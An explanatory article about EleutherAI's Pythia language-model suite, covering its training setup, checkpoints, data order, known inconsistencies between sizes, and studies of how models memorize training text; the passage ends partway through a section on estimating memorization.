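# The Pythia model suite and the study of how language models learn and memorize

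## How language models are trained, and what outsiders could study before 2023

Pythia is a set of language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released in 2023 together with their training text and many saved states from each training run. A language model is a program that predicts text, and every modern chatbot is built on one. Companies and research groups had published language models before, but outsiders mostly lacked a record of which text a model had received, in what order, and what it could do at each stage of training. EleutherAI built Pythia to supply that record. Researchers have since used it to study how models memorize text, pick up facts and biases, and form internal mechanisms.

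### From a sentence to a training run

Before a language model can use text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, so "The ferry leaves at noon." might become six tokens, the five words and the full stop. Rarer words are split into several tokens. The usual method for building the vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbours that often occur together, so the vocabulary depends on the text the developers use. BigScience, a year-long volunteer project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, reported in *BLOOM* (2022) that early versions of its tokenizer had stored entire web addresses as single tokens because some documents contained so many duplicates. With the final vocabulary of 250,680 entries, English text took about 1.15 tokens per word.

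The model itself is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters or weights. The models in this section have between 60 million and 176 billion of them. Given "The ferry leaves at", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that really follows, and the loss measures how bad the forecast was. At a single position the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If "noon" had a probability of 5%, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Over a text of N predicted tokens, the loss is the average:

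L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Loss per token is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, many of them easy. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) therefore converted losses to bits per byte by multiplying the loss by the number of tokens per byte of text and dividing by ln 2. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 produced about 0.29 tokens per byte on the paper's corpus, so a loss of 3.0 per token is roughly 1.27 bits per byte.

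To lower the loss, the training software groups many sequences of text into a batch. It calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the batch's average loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. One such update is a training step. The ferry sentence would be part of a sequence of, typically, 2,048 tokens, and the batch would contain hundreds or thousands of sequences. If two models use different batch sizes, they may have trained on different amounts of text by the same step. BigScience used 256 sequences per batch for its smallest BLOOM model and 2,048 for its largest, so after 1,000 steps the smallest had trained on about half a billion tokens and the largest on more than four billion.

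The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Engineers usually raise it from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it over the rest of the run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for the largest of Meta's OPT models, in which the rate would rise over the first 2,000 steps and then fall to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens. All else equal, the ferry sentence would move the parameters more just after the warm-up than near the end. An epoch is one full pass through the training text, and large models often train for little more than one. BLOOM's corpus held about 341 billion tokens, and the largest BLOOM model trained on those plus 25 billion repeated ones.

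At least two parts of a training run are random: the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. Meta's team drew the starting values from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.006. A number called the random seed fixes both the starting values and the document order. Repeating the run with a different seed but the same recipe produces a somewhat different model.

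A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training after a failure. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of the largest OPT run within two months, along with an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and after each manual restart training resumed from the last saved checkpoint. The BLOOM team saved a checkpoint every three hours. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, a full checkpoint of the 176-billion-parameter model took 2.3 terabytes, including the optimizer state, the running statistics needed to continue training. The weights alone, which are enough to run the model, took 329 gigabytes. A hundred weights-only copies would fill about 33 terabytes, which is an ordinary reason for a laboratory to publish only the last one.

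### What a researcher can learn from finished models and from checkpoints

The simplest kind of study examines a finished model and needs only one set of weights. A researcher might enter "The ferry leaves at", record the probability the model assigns to "noon" as the next word, and perhaps look inside the network for the components that produce that probability. Such a study can show what the model does and sometimes how, but it gives no direct evidence of when the behaviour appeared during training or which training texts caused it.

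Other studies compare finished models of different sizes, for instance to see whether a larger model gives "noon" a higher probability. Such studies established the scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its loss. These comparisons isolate the effect of size only if the models are otherwise the same. If the larger model was also trained on different text, a difference in behaviour could come from the size or the text.

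A researcher can also follow a single model through training by giving the same words to successive checkpoints. This shows when the probability of "noon" rose, and whether it rose gradually or suddenly. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the researcher can tell. With checkpoints from only steps 10,000 and 100,000, the change could have happened anywhere in the 90,000 steps between them.

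Checkpoints show when a model changed, but not why. Suppose the probability of "noon" jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. The batches between them may have included the ferry sentence or a run of timetables, or the model may simply have been getting better at English. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs the data order, which is the exact sequence in which the text reached the model. With the data order and a full checkpoint, a researcher can also go back to the checkpoint, change one feature of the remaining text, train to the end and compare the result with the original model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, argued that comparing models trained on two different datasets is no substitute, because too many other things change along with the feature being studied, possibly including the effect of the order itself. Testing whether a text's place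 in training affects how well a model memorizes it also requires knowing that place.

Some teams had studied how models change during training before 2023. As Biderman and colleagues noted, these teams had overwhelmingly used models or checkpoints that were not public, so other groups could not check the results or use the same training runs to study new questions.

### EleutherAI and the Pile

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black, wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI had announced that year. They needed text to train it, and on December 31, 2020, the group released the Pile, an English corpus of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources. By weight, 18% of it is filtered web pages, 14% biomedical papers and 12% books. The rest includes computer code, court opinions and emails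 from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

Two features of the Pile matter for later studies. First, Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they considered best, so in one epoch a model sees the Wikipedia text three times, the biomedical papers twice and the web pages once. Second, the documents are in random order, as *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) explains. Because the subjects are mixed throughout, it is easier to separate the effect of when a model sees a text from the effect of the text's subject.

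The group then used the Pile to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in early 2022. By 2023, when EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit institute, many other organizations were training large models, and it turned towards studying how such models work. The Pile, which contains copyrighted books and subtitles, has since become less openly available. A Danish anti-piracy group had the book collection taken down in July 2023, and by 2024 the whole corpus had gone from its original site, though copies still circulate.

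### What the earlier suites lacked

A suite is a family of models from one developer in several sizes. Biderman and colleagues compared six existing suites before presenting their own. For each suite, they counted, in principle, the checkpoints of the model that had the fewest, because a study across sizes can use only the checkpoints available at every size.

| Suite | Developer | Parameters | Checkpoints | Main gaps |
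|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 1 | Training data not public |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Not disclosed for the models on offer | 1 | Weights and data closed |
| T5 | Google | 60 million to 11 billion | 1 | Finished models only |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 125 million to 20 billion | 30 | Code, tokenizer, data and order differ between models |
| OPT | Meta | 125 million to 175 billion | 2 | Training data not public |
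| BLOOM | BigScience | 560 million to 176 billion | 8 | Data partly restricted, undocumented skips |

GPT-3 was the most capable of these when it appeared and the hardest to study. Researchers could reach it only through a paid interface, and OpenAI limited the kinds of research they could do. Because of the price, Gao and colleagues used only a tenth of the test text for most of the sources when they measured GPT-3's loss on the Pile. OpenAI also had not published the sizes of the four models on offer, which were similar but not identical to those in its GPT-3 paper. Gao and colleagues assumed that the smallest had 2.7 billion parameters, but Gao later estimated 350 million, a figure most researchers adopted. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly eight, enough to move the smallest model a long way on any graph of performance against size.

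Meta's team presented OPT as a remedy. Zhang and colleagues released the weights of every size up to 66 billion parameters, offered the 175-billion-parameter model to researchers on request, and published the logbook of its training. They did not release the training text. Its raw components were available elsewhere, but an outsider would have had to repeat Meta's selection, filtering and deduplication, and still would not have known the order in which Meta fed the text to the models. Biderman and colleagues counted fewer than ten public checkpoints, for only three of the nine sizes, although at least one earlier study had used others that Meta had not released. Meta's engineers also intervened during the largest run. When the loss shot up, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and at one point they briefly tried a different optimizer. A change in the model's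 behaviour at one of these points might come from the intervention rather than the training text.

EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models had public weights, public data and the most checkpoints of the six, but they were not designed as a suite. The group had built them over two years with different code, and the models differed in tokenizer and in the make-up and order of their data. When such models are compared, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the data. Researchers still treated them as a consistent series because they had nothing better. Nicholas Carlini's team, which in 2022 measured how memorization grows with model size, repeatedly noted the lack of suitable models and settled for GPT-Neo.

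BLOOM came closest to what was needed. Its developers trained the models mostly on the same text in a known order. But they could openly distribute only 223 of the 498 components of their corpus, because of licences, privacy and agreements with the owners, and researchers had to apply for the rest. Biderman and colleagues added that when a run became unstable, the BLOOM team rewound it and skipped the text involved, which left small, undocumented differences in the training data between model sizes. *BLOOM* seems to conflict with this, since it mentions a single spike in the loss, a quick recovery and a public log of every problem. But that log covers the largest model, and Biderman and colleagues were describing the whole family, so the two accounts may both be right. It is unknown how much text the skips affected.

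The shortage of BLOOM checkpoints is better documented, because later researchers encountered it. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) follows three sizes of BLOOM, which had only six, eight and four valid intermediate checkpoints. For *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), the researchers found the checkpoints too far apart for detailed work and trained their own model of about 257 million parameters.

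From this survey Biderman and colleagues drew three requirements for a suite that could support scientific work:

- **Public access.** The developers release the models, and the training data are public too.
- **Training provenance.** Intermediate checkpoints are available, all models receive the data in the same order, and a researcher can link each checkpoint to the exact text that came before it. The developers also document the training procedure and its settings.
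- **Consistency across scale.** The models span several orders of magnitude in size, follow one coherent design, and stay reasonably close to common practice for large models.

The researchers who wrote this list were also building Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints per model, so it unsurprisingly meets criteria that the others do not. But Meta's and BigScience's own papers confirm the limits on their data, so the evidence for the main failings does not come only from Pythia's creators. The list is also narrow, with no criteria for the models' capabilities or for repeated training runs with different random seeds.

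## What the suite contains and what it holds constant

Pythia has sixteen main models. EleutherAI trained eight sizes, from about 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, then again on a deduplicated copy with near-identical documents removed. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of every run. Within each set of eight, all sizes received the same text in the same order, and most studies that use Pythia depend on this control. Some other features of the training differ between sizes, and a few of these differences are large enough to affect results.

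### The models

Every Pythia model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The length of each list is the model's width. In each layer, an attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens.

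The parameter counts below come from *pythia-6.9b*, EleutherAI's documentation page for one of the models, and the training times come from Biderman and colleagues. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Without embeddings (millions) | Layers | Width | Heads | Peak learning rate | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70 | 19 | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.001 | 510 |
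| 160M | 162 | 85 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.0006 | 1,030 |
| 410M | 405 | 302 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.0003 | 2,540 |
| 1B | 1,012 | 806 | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.0003 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1,415 | 1,209 | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.0002 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2,775 | 2,518 | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6,857 | 6,444 | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 11,846 | 11,327 | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 | 72,300 |

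The embeddings are two large tables. One converts each input token into a list of numbers, and the other converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. They grow with the vocabulary and the width, but not with the number of layers, so they make up 73% of the 70M model and only 4% of the 12B model. The largest model is 168 times the size of the smallest with embeddings included, and 599 times without them. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses, and the choice can change the shape of a graph of behaviour against size.

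The parameters outside the embeddings number roughly 12 × layers × width². Depth and width do not rise together across the suite. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model but is larger because it is twice as wide. It also has only 8 heads, each with 256 dimensions, while the 410M model has 16 heads with 64 dimensions each. Treating 410M, 1B and 1.4B as a smooth series is therefore risky in studies of depth or individual heads.

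The design largely follows GPT-3, with changes that had become common by 2022. In every layer, a token can draw on all earlier tokens, whereas GPT-3 alternated such layers with sparser ones. The models encode word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer process the same input in parallel, not in sequence. EleutherAI kept the input and output embeddings separate because earlier work suggested that this makes a model's internals easier to study. It also reused the tokenizer it had built from the Pile for GPT-NeoX-20B.

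For several of these choices, EleutherAI put consistency ahead of performance. Other developers had reported that the parallel layout makes models with fewer than about 6 billion parameters less accurate, but EleutherAI used it at every size. The models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Pythia 6.9B got 67.3% of the items right, and OPT's 6.7-billion-parameter model got 67.7%.

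EleutherAI later added two smaller models, with 14 million and 31 million parameters. A March 2025 copy of the project's README, made by the software index Ecosyste.ms, dates them to November 2023. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, researchers who study the internal workings of models had asked for smaller models with the same training setup. Both models have six layers. Embeddings make up 92% of the 14M model's parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the layers. Both apparently carried the wrong corpus label for a time, which affects later comparisons between random seeds.

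### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

Each Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and every run lasted 143,000 steps:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per run

EleutherAI trained the models on about 300 billion tokens each to match GPT-3 and OPT. The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the standard models were trained on only about nine-tenths of it. Researchers who want to know how often a name occurred in training therefore have to count it in that portion, not in the whole corpus.

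The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, the models trained on it reached the end of the corpus near step 98,700 and began a second pass. By step 143,000 they had made about 1.45 passes and had trained on about 93 billion tokens twice.

The first checkpoint, step 0, holds the random starting weights. Ten more follow at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, then 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, for a total of 154. The first 11 checkpoints fall within the first 0.4% of the run so that researchers can study the start of training, when models change quickly.

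After step 1,000 the gap between checkpoints is 2.1 billion tokens, which is too wide for some questions. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, a 2026 release, accompanies a study of the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training the 160M model did worse than chance at this task, and the public checkpoints were too sparse to show the dip clearly. The researchers retrained the model for 10,000 steps, saved it every 50 steps through the transition and found the lowest point at step 2,850. They used a different random seed, so the low point in EleutherAI's own run may come somewhat earlier or later.

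Intermediate checkpoints are a good record of one run, but the learning-rate schedule also makes them poor substitutes for finished models trained on less text. After the warm-up, the rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. Halfway through, at step 71,500, it was still at about 55% of the peak. If EleutherAI had planned to stop there, after 150 billion tokens, the rate would have reached its minimum by then, and the resulting model would probably have had a lower loss than the actual checkpoint.

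### How a researcher recovers a batch

The data order in Pythia is an order of sequences, not documents. The data-loading software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, so one sequence can contain the end of a court opinion and the beginning of an email. The software then shuffles the sequences and groups them into batches.

EleutherAI published the result as files of token numbers, already shuffled. According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, a researcher downloads the files for one of the two corpora, joins them into a single file and runs a small program called the batch viewer with the first and last steps of interest. The program saves the tokens of the batches in that range, and the tokenizer converts them back into text.

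Each batch contains 1,024 sequences. If the first sequence is number 0, the batch for step s contains sequences 1,024 × (s − 1) to 1,024 × s − 1. The last batch before the checkpoint at step 50,000 therefore contains sequences 51,198,976 to 51,199,999. The batch viewer numbers the first batch 0, so users can easily be off by one.

EleutherAI recommends these files over tokenizing the Pile again, because a new copy might not preserve the order. A single token added or lost near the start would shift all the text after it. Joining the pieces for a full retraining on the deduplicated corpus takes more than a day but needs little memory. EleutherAI supplies a checksum, a short code that researchers can use to confirm that their copy is intact.

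If a model's behaviour changes between steps 50,000 and 51,000, a researcher can use these files to list all 1,024,000 sequences that it received in between.

### What the training cost

Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 processors, and the 12B model used more than half of that. It ran on 256 processors for just under twelve days, while the 70M model ran on 32 for about 16 hours. EleutherAI trained a set of models on each of two corpora, then trained both sets again to replace an early version of the suite. Biderman and colleagues put the total at 544,280 GPU-hours, four times the figure for one set. The true total was probably higher, because the first round did not use Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention that was used in the second.

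The batch size of 1,024 sequences was four to eight times the usual size for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI's small models trained without trouble at this size, although earlier research had suggested that they would train badly. The large batches also let EleutherAI spread the 70M model over 32 processors instead of 4, which made the run eight times faster.

Cost is also why the original suite has only one run for each size and corpus. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million, and decided their money was better spent training one copy of each model.

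### What deduplication did for performance

EleutherAI removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which condenses each document into a short fingerprint and compares fingerprints to estimate how much two documents overlap. Two documents counted as duplicates if their estimated similarity exceeded 0.87. Removing the duplicates cut the corpus by 38%, from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

Earlier studies had found that language models perform better when trained on deduplicated text. Biderman and colleagues tested both sets of models on eight benchmarks and found no clear benefit. On LAMBADA, the finished 12B models scored 70.5% with the standard corpus and 71.0% with the deduplicated one. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, they scored 76.0% and 76.3%. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the deduplicated models did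 better at the two largest sizes and worse at the other six.

LAMBADA is a partial exception, with the deduplicated models scoring higher at all eight sizes, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Most of the gaps could be due to chance, but eight in the same direction suggest a small real advantage on this task. The second pass through the data did not cause this advantage. At step 93,000, the last step EleutherAI tested before that pass, the deduplicated models were already ahead at seven sizes and tied at the eighth.

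Between step 93,000 and the end of training, the 160M model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 39.8% to 34.2% with the deduplicated corpus and from 36.8% to 32.8% with the standard corpus. The second pass over the deduplicated corpus can't fully explain the decline, because the run on the standard corpus never reached a second pass. The 70M model declined in the same way, so at these sizes the last checkpoint is not always the best one.

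Biderman and colleagues offered two possible reasons why deduplication did not bring the gains seen in earlier studies. The Pile deliberately repeats its better sources, and these repeats may not do the harm that accidental ones do. Alternatively, the earlier gains may have depended on the quality of the text those studies used. Deduplication probably removed many of the deliberate repeats, which would have changed the balance between sources as well as the amount of repetition. Any difference between a standard and a deduplicated model, including the deduplicated models' lower rate of memorization, could then come partly from the changed mixture.

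### What "same data, same order" means

EleutherAI says that, for each of the two corpora, at each of the 143,000 training steps, models of all eight sizes receive the same batch of 1,024 sequences. Two models trained on the same corpus to the same step have therefore seen the same text in the same order, including any repeats.

Only models trained on the same corpus see the same data in the same order. The abstract of the Pythia paper describes sixteen models trained on data "in the exact same order", but a standard and a deduplicated model cannot have the same batches because they draw on different collections of text. At step 50,000, they have received the same number of tokens but different documents.

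The claim also does not cover the starting weights. EleutherAI used the random seed 1234 for all the original runs, but the weight matrices of a 70M and a 12B model have different shapes, so the same seed cannot give them the same values. The training step at which the two models begin to behave differently therefore depends on their size, their random starting values, and any settings that EleutherAI varied with size.

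### Where the sizes differ in more than size

The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the two largest. Lowering the rate for larger models is common practice, since they tend to become unstable at high rates, but it means that size and learning rate change together. If the 70M model learns a pattern by step 5,000 and the 12B model by step 8,000, the difference could come from either. Claims about how size affects the speed of learning are therefore weaker than they look. Comparisons between runs at the same size and step, such as a standard and a deduplicated 410M model, avoid this problem because both runs used the same rate.

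The first public version of the suite, version 0, had more serious inconsistencies. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about 4 million tokens, twice the size of the others, and so reached 300 billion tokens in 71,500 steps. EleutherAI doubled the step labels for these three models so that equal labels stood for equal amounts of text, which means the 1.4B checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from step 500. The learning rate also fell to zero in the 6.9B and 12B runs but only to a tenth of its peak in the smaller ones. Comparisons across sizes in version 0 therefore mix the effect of model size with the effects of different numbers of updates and different learning-rate schedules.

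EleutherAI retrained all the models with uniform settings, added the eleven checkpoints before step 1,000, and on March 31, 2023, overwrote the old files with version 1. The old models remain available under names that end in "v0". Because the new models took over the old names, a study from early 2023 may have used either version, and only the download date can show which. EleutherAI had also renamed the models that January to include embeddings in the parameter count, so 19M became 70M and 13B became 12B. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark scores between the two versions, which is reassuring for studies of finished models but weaker evidence for studies of training, because two models can learn differently and still reach the same score.

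According to the README in Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI trained the 1B model in the bf16 number format and all the others in fp16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but bf16 covers a far wider range with less precision. The largest value fp16 can represent is 65,504. The team switched because the 1B model's loss had spiked late in training with fp16, and nothing else fixed it. The settings published by Biderman and colleagues list fp16 for the whole suite, so someone who read only the paper would not learn of the change. It probably matters little for benchmark scores, but it matters more for research on rounding, unusually large values inside the network or the causes of loss spikes. The 1B model also has an unusual shape, so if it departs from a trend that the other seven models follow, the reason may be its shape or number format rather than its size.

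**Starting weights of the largest models.** Users reported in issue 135 of the code repository that EleutherAI had initialized the 6.9B model, and perhaps the 12B model, differently from the rest of the suite. An unsigned online note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, attributes this to a line missing from both models' settings. EleutherAI has not listed the difference among the changes on its model pages, and the paper gives one initialization method for all sizes. Under that method, many of the weight matrices start with random values whose standard deviation is √(2 ÷ (5 × width)), or about 0.0099 for the 6.9B model. The step 0 checkpoints are public, so anyone can check the report by measuring the standard deviation of the actual starting weights.

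If the report is right, comparisons between the largest models and the rest are less reliable, especially in the first few thousand steps, when the starting values have the most influence. Any sudden change in a trend between 2.8B and 6.9B would also be in doubt. Trends among the six smaller models would not be affected.

**The 2.8B model.** Pietro Lesci and colleagues left this size out of a 2024 study of memorization because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. If they don't, a researcher who looks up the batches before step 50,000 would get text that this model received at some other time. That would undermine any study that links the 2.8B model's behaviour at a given step to particular batches, but not studies that only test the model or follow its scores through training without regard to which text it had received. The mismatch is only suspected, but a cautious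 study of data order can leave out this size and still have seven others.

Some checkpoints were listed but had no weights. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the Hugging Face user yumpus asked for one missing file, and a later comment listed nine other 12B checkpoints and one 1B checkpoint without weights. EleutherAI uploaded the 12B files and promised to upload the 1B file. Studies that used these models before the upload may have gaps in their curves, mostly between steps 35,000 and 59,000 of the 12B run.

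These flaws do not affect the most basic comparison, between checkpoints of the same model, because it does not require the learning rate, number format or starting weights to match those of another size. The effect of size is harder to study, and a result is more convincing if it appears across several neighbouring sizes and does not depend on the 1B model or on the step from 2.8B to 6.9B.

### Which files are still public

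The weights are on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify them. To resume a run exactly where it left off, a researcher also needs the optimizer state. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which the batches pushed it) and one of their squares. At each step it retains 90% of the first average and 95% of the second. After 60 steps less than 5% of the old second average remains, so a run restarted from the weights alone can rebuild both fairly quickly, but by then its weights differ from those of the original run. If an experiment changes one feature of the text and compares the result with the original model, some of the difference will come from the restart rather than the text.

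The README copied in March 2025 offered optimizer states only for the final step of each run. Researchers who wanted others had to email EleutherAI, which said that the files were large and that it expected little demand. More are now available. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, an undated documentation page, lists optimizer states for all 154 checkpoints of the 1B model. EleutherAI has a similar repository for the largest model, *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1*, where a user has opened a discussion titled "Missing files?". The unsigned note describes many optimizer-state files for other sizes but uneven coverage. For any model other than the 1B, a researcher should check that the files for a particular step are listed before planning an experiment that needs them.

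Even a complete set of files does not guarantee an exact replay. Training a large model splits the arithmetic over many processors, and changing the number of processors or using a newer version of the software can change the rounding. A careful researcher tests the setup by resuming from a checkpoint without changing anything and checking whether the loss matches the original. That run can then serve as the baseline for the altered run, so that any hardware differences from the original training are common to both.

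Access to the training text is less reliable than access to the weights. EleutherAI directs readers to the Pile's official website, but the corpus was no longer there by 2024, after the dispute over its collection of copyrighted books. In practice, only the tokenized files on Hugging Face remain. The README pointed to them in March 2025, and EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, a later set of runs with other random seeds, includes shuffled training data for each seed.

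Tokenized text is easy to turn back into ordinary text, so these files raise the same copyright problem as the original corpus. If a rights holder had them removed, researchers could still study the finished models and their checkpoints. But new groups could no longer look up what text a model was trained on at a given step, or check the studies that depend on that information, unless they got a copy from someone who already had one. Even while the files stay online, some universities and companies may be unwilling to store the books.

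## Does it matter when in training a text appears?

If models memorized text seen late in training more readily than text seen early, a developer could protect personal data by training on it first. Pythia's creators tested this in 2023 using the published data order and found that order made little difference. In 2024 another group studied the same models with a different method and found that order did matter, but the two groups measured different things, which both called memorization.

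### Two ways to measure memorization

A training text is extractable if a model, given 32 consecutive tokens from it, reproduces the next 32 exactly when it always picks the most likely token. Suppose the Pile contains a ferry company's notice whose first 32 tokens end with "The ferry leaves at", and a researcher enters those tokens. If the model gives "noon" the highest probability, the software adds "noon" to the input and the model predicts again, until it has produced 32 tokens. A single wrong token, such as "Monday" where the notice has "Sunday", means the notice is not extractable, even if the other 31 match.

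This test needs only one model, and it corresponds to a real harm, the word-for-word release of private or copyrighted text. But it is so strict that a continuation can fail by differing from the training text in only a few words, and Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) print examples in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They instead count the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), another study of Pythia, also questions whether the 32-token rule is a robust definition.

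The test can also count text as memorized when it isn't. For example, a model can correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers that was not in its training data. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), earlier extraction studies often confused memorized text with sequences that are just common.

Counterfactual memorization avoids this problem by measuring how much better a model predicts a text than it would have without training on it. Suppose the model gives the whole ferry notice a log-probability of −150, and would have given it −156 without that training. The counterfactual memorization is the difference, 6, so training on the notice made it about 400 times as probable (e⁶ ≈ 403). The notice may still be far from extractable. For the list of numbers, the two values would be almost equal, so its counterfactual memorization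 would be near zero even though the list is extractable.

Nobody can observe the second value, because a model has either trained on the notice or not. Researchers can train extra models without the notice and compare, but this takes too much compute for large models and many texts. Averaging over several such models also shows only what a type of model tends to memorize, not what one particular model memorized.

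### The 2023 test

Biderman and colleagues began by predicting that a model would be more likely to recite text word for word if it saw that text late in training. Several of them pictured a transformer as adding new information to its internal representations and then reworking old and new together into something better, which would leave less time to work in late text.

To test this, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. A full run contains about 146 million sequences. They chose 32 largely arbitrarily, since trying every reasonable combination of lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models. They then counted the 12B model's extractable sequences in each group of 512, in training order, which gives about 286,000 counts for the standard corpus.

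They compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events fall in an interval when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ per group, the probability of finding exactly k is:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With an average of 5.12, for example, about 17.5% of groups would contain exactly five extractable sequences and 0.6% would contain none. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, equals the average. Biderman and colleagues checked the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which plots the sorted observed counts against the counts the distribution predicts at the same ranks. If the fit is perfect, the points lie on a diagonal line.

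The points lay very close to it for both corpora, and groups of other sizes gave similar results. Biderman and colleagues concluded that extractable sequences were no denser at the beginning or end of training than elsewhere, and that developers could not reduce memorization by moving sensitive text to either end. They still recommended putting such text first, because if the model memorizes it, the developer may notice in an early checkpoint, before paying for the rest of the run.

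### What the Poisson fit could miss

A constant rate produces Poisson counts, but a rate that drifts slightly produces counts that look almost the same. The plot pools the 286,000 counts from all the groups and ignores their order, so shuffling them would not change it. A trend over training would appear only indirectly, as slightly more spread than in a Poisson distribution.

These numbers are illustrative, not data from Pythia. Suppose that 1% of sequences are extractable, an average of 5.12 per group, and that the rate rises linearly from 10% below this average at the start of training to 10% above it at the end. A text at the end would then be 22% more likely to be extractable than one at the start. The drift would add 0.512² ÷ 3, or about 0.087, to a variance of 5.12, an increase of 1.7%. The standard deviation would rise from 2.26 to 2.28 sequences, which would not be visible on the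 plot because the counts are whole numbers.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) puts the extractable share for Pythia 12B at 1.62%, or about 8.3 sequences per group, which is somewhat higher than in the illustration. At that rate, the same drift would raise the variance by 2.8%. Simply comparing the two halves of training would have revealed the drift. In the illustration, the first half averages 4.86 extractable sequences per group and the second half 5.38, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of less than 0.01. The Poisson fit is better evidence against a strong trend than against a small drift like this one. If the rate doubled over the run, the variance would rise by 19% in the illustration and by about 31% at the real rate, which should be visible.

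Repeated text weakens the test further. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts found that 94% of the sequences memorized by the 6.9B model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or roughly 29 times over a full run. EleutherAI shuffled the data, so the copies of such a text are scattered through training. If the model can reproduce the text at the end, each copy adds to the count at its own position, whether early or late. The counts could therefore look even throughout training even if order mattered a good deal for texts that occur only once.

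### Estimating the effect of training on a text

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to estimate counterfactual memorization without training any new models. It uses difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy that only some regions adopted. The method compares the change in those regions with the change over the same period in regions without the policy. For Pythia, the "policy" is training on a text, and the comparison group is a set of texts held out of training.

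They estimate the average effect for all texts that the model received at a given step, not for each text separately. Let g be that step and c the checkpoint at which the researcher measures the effect. The estimate is:

M(g, c) = [Y(trained, c) − Y(trained, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g − 1)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the whole text. "Trained" refers to the texts from step g, and "held-out" to the comparison texts. The first bracket is how much the model improved on the trained texts between just before step g and checkpoint c. The second bracket estimates how much of that improvement would have happened anyway, because the model was getting better at English in general.

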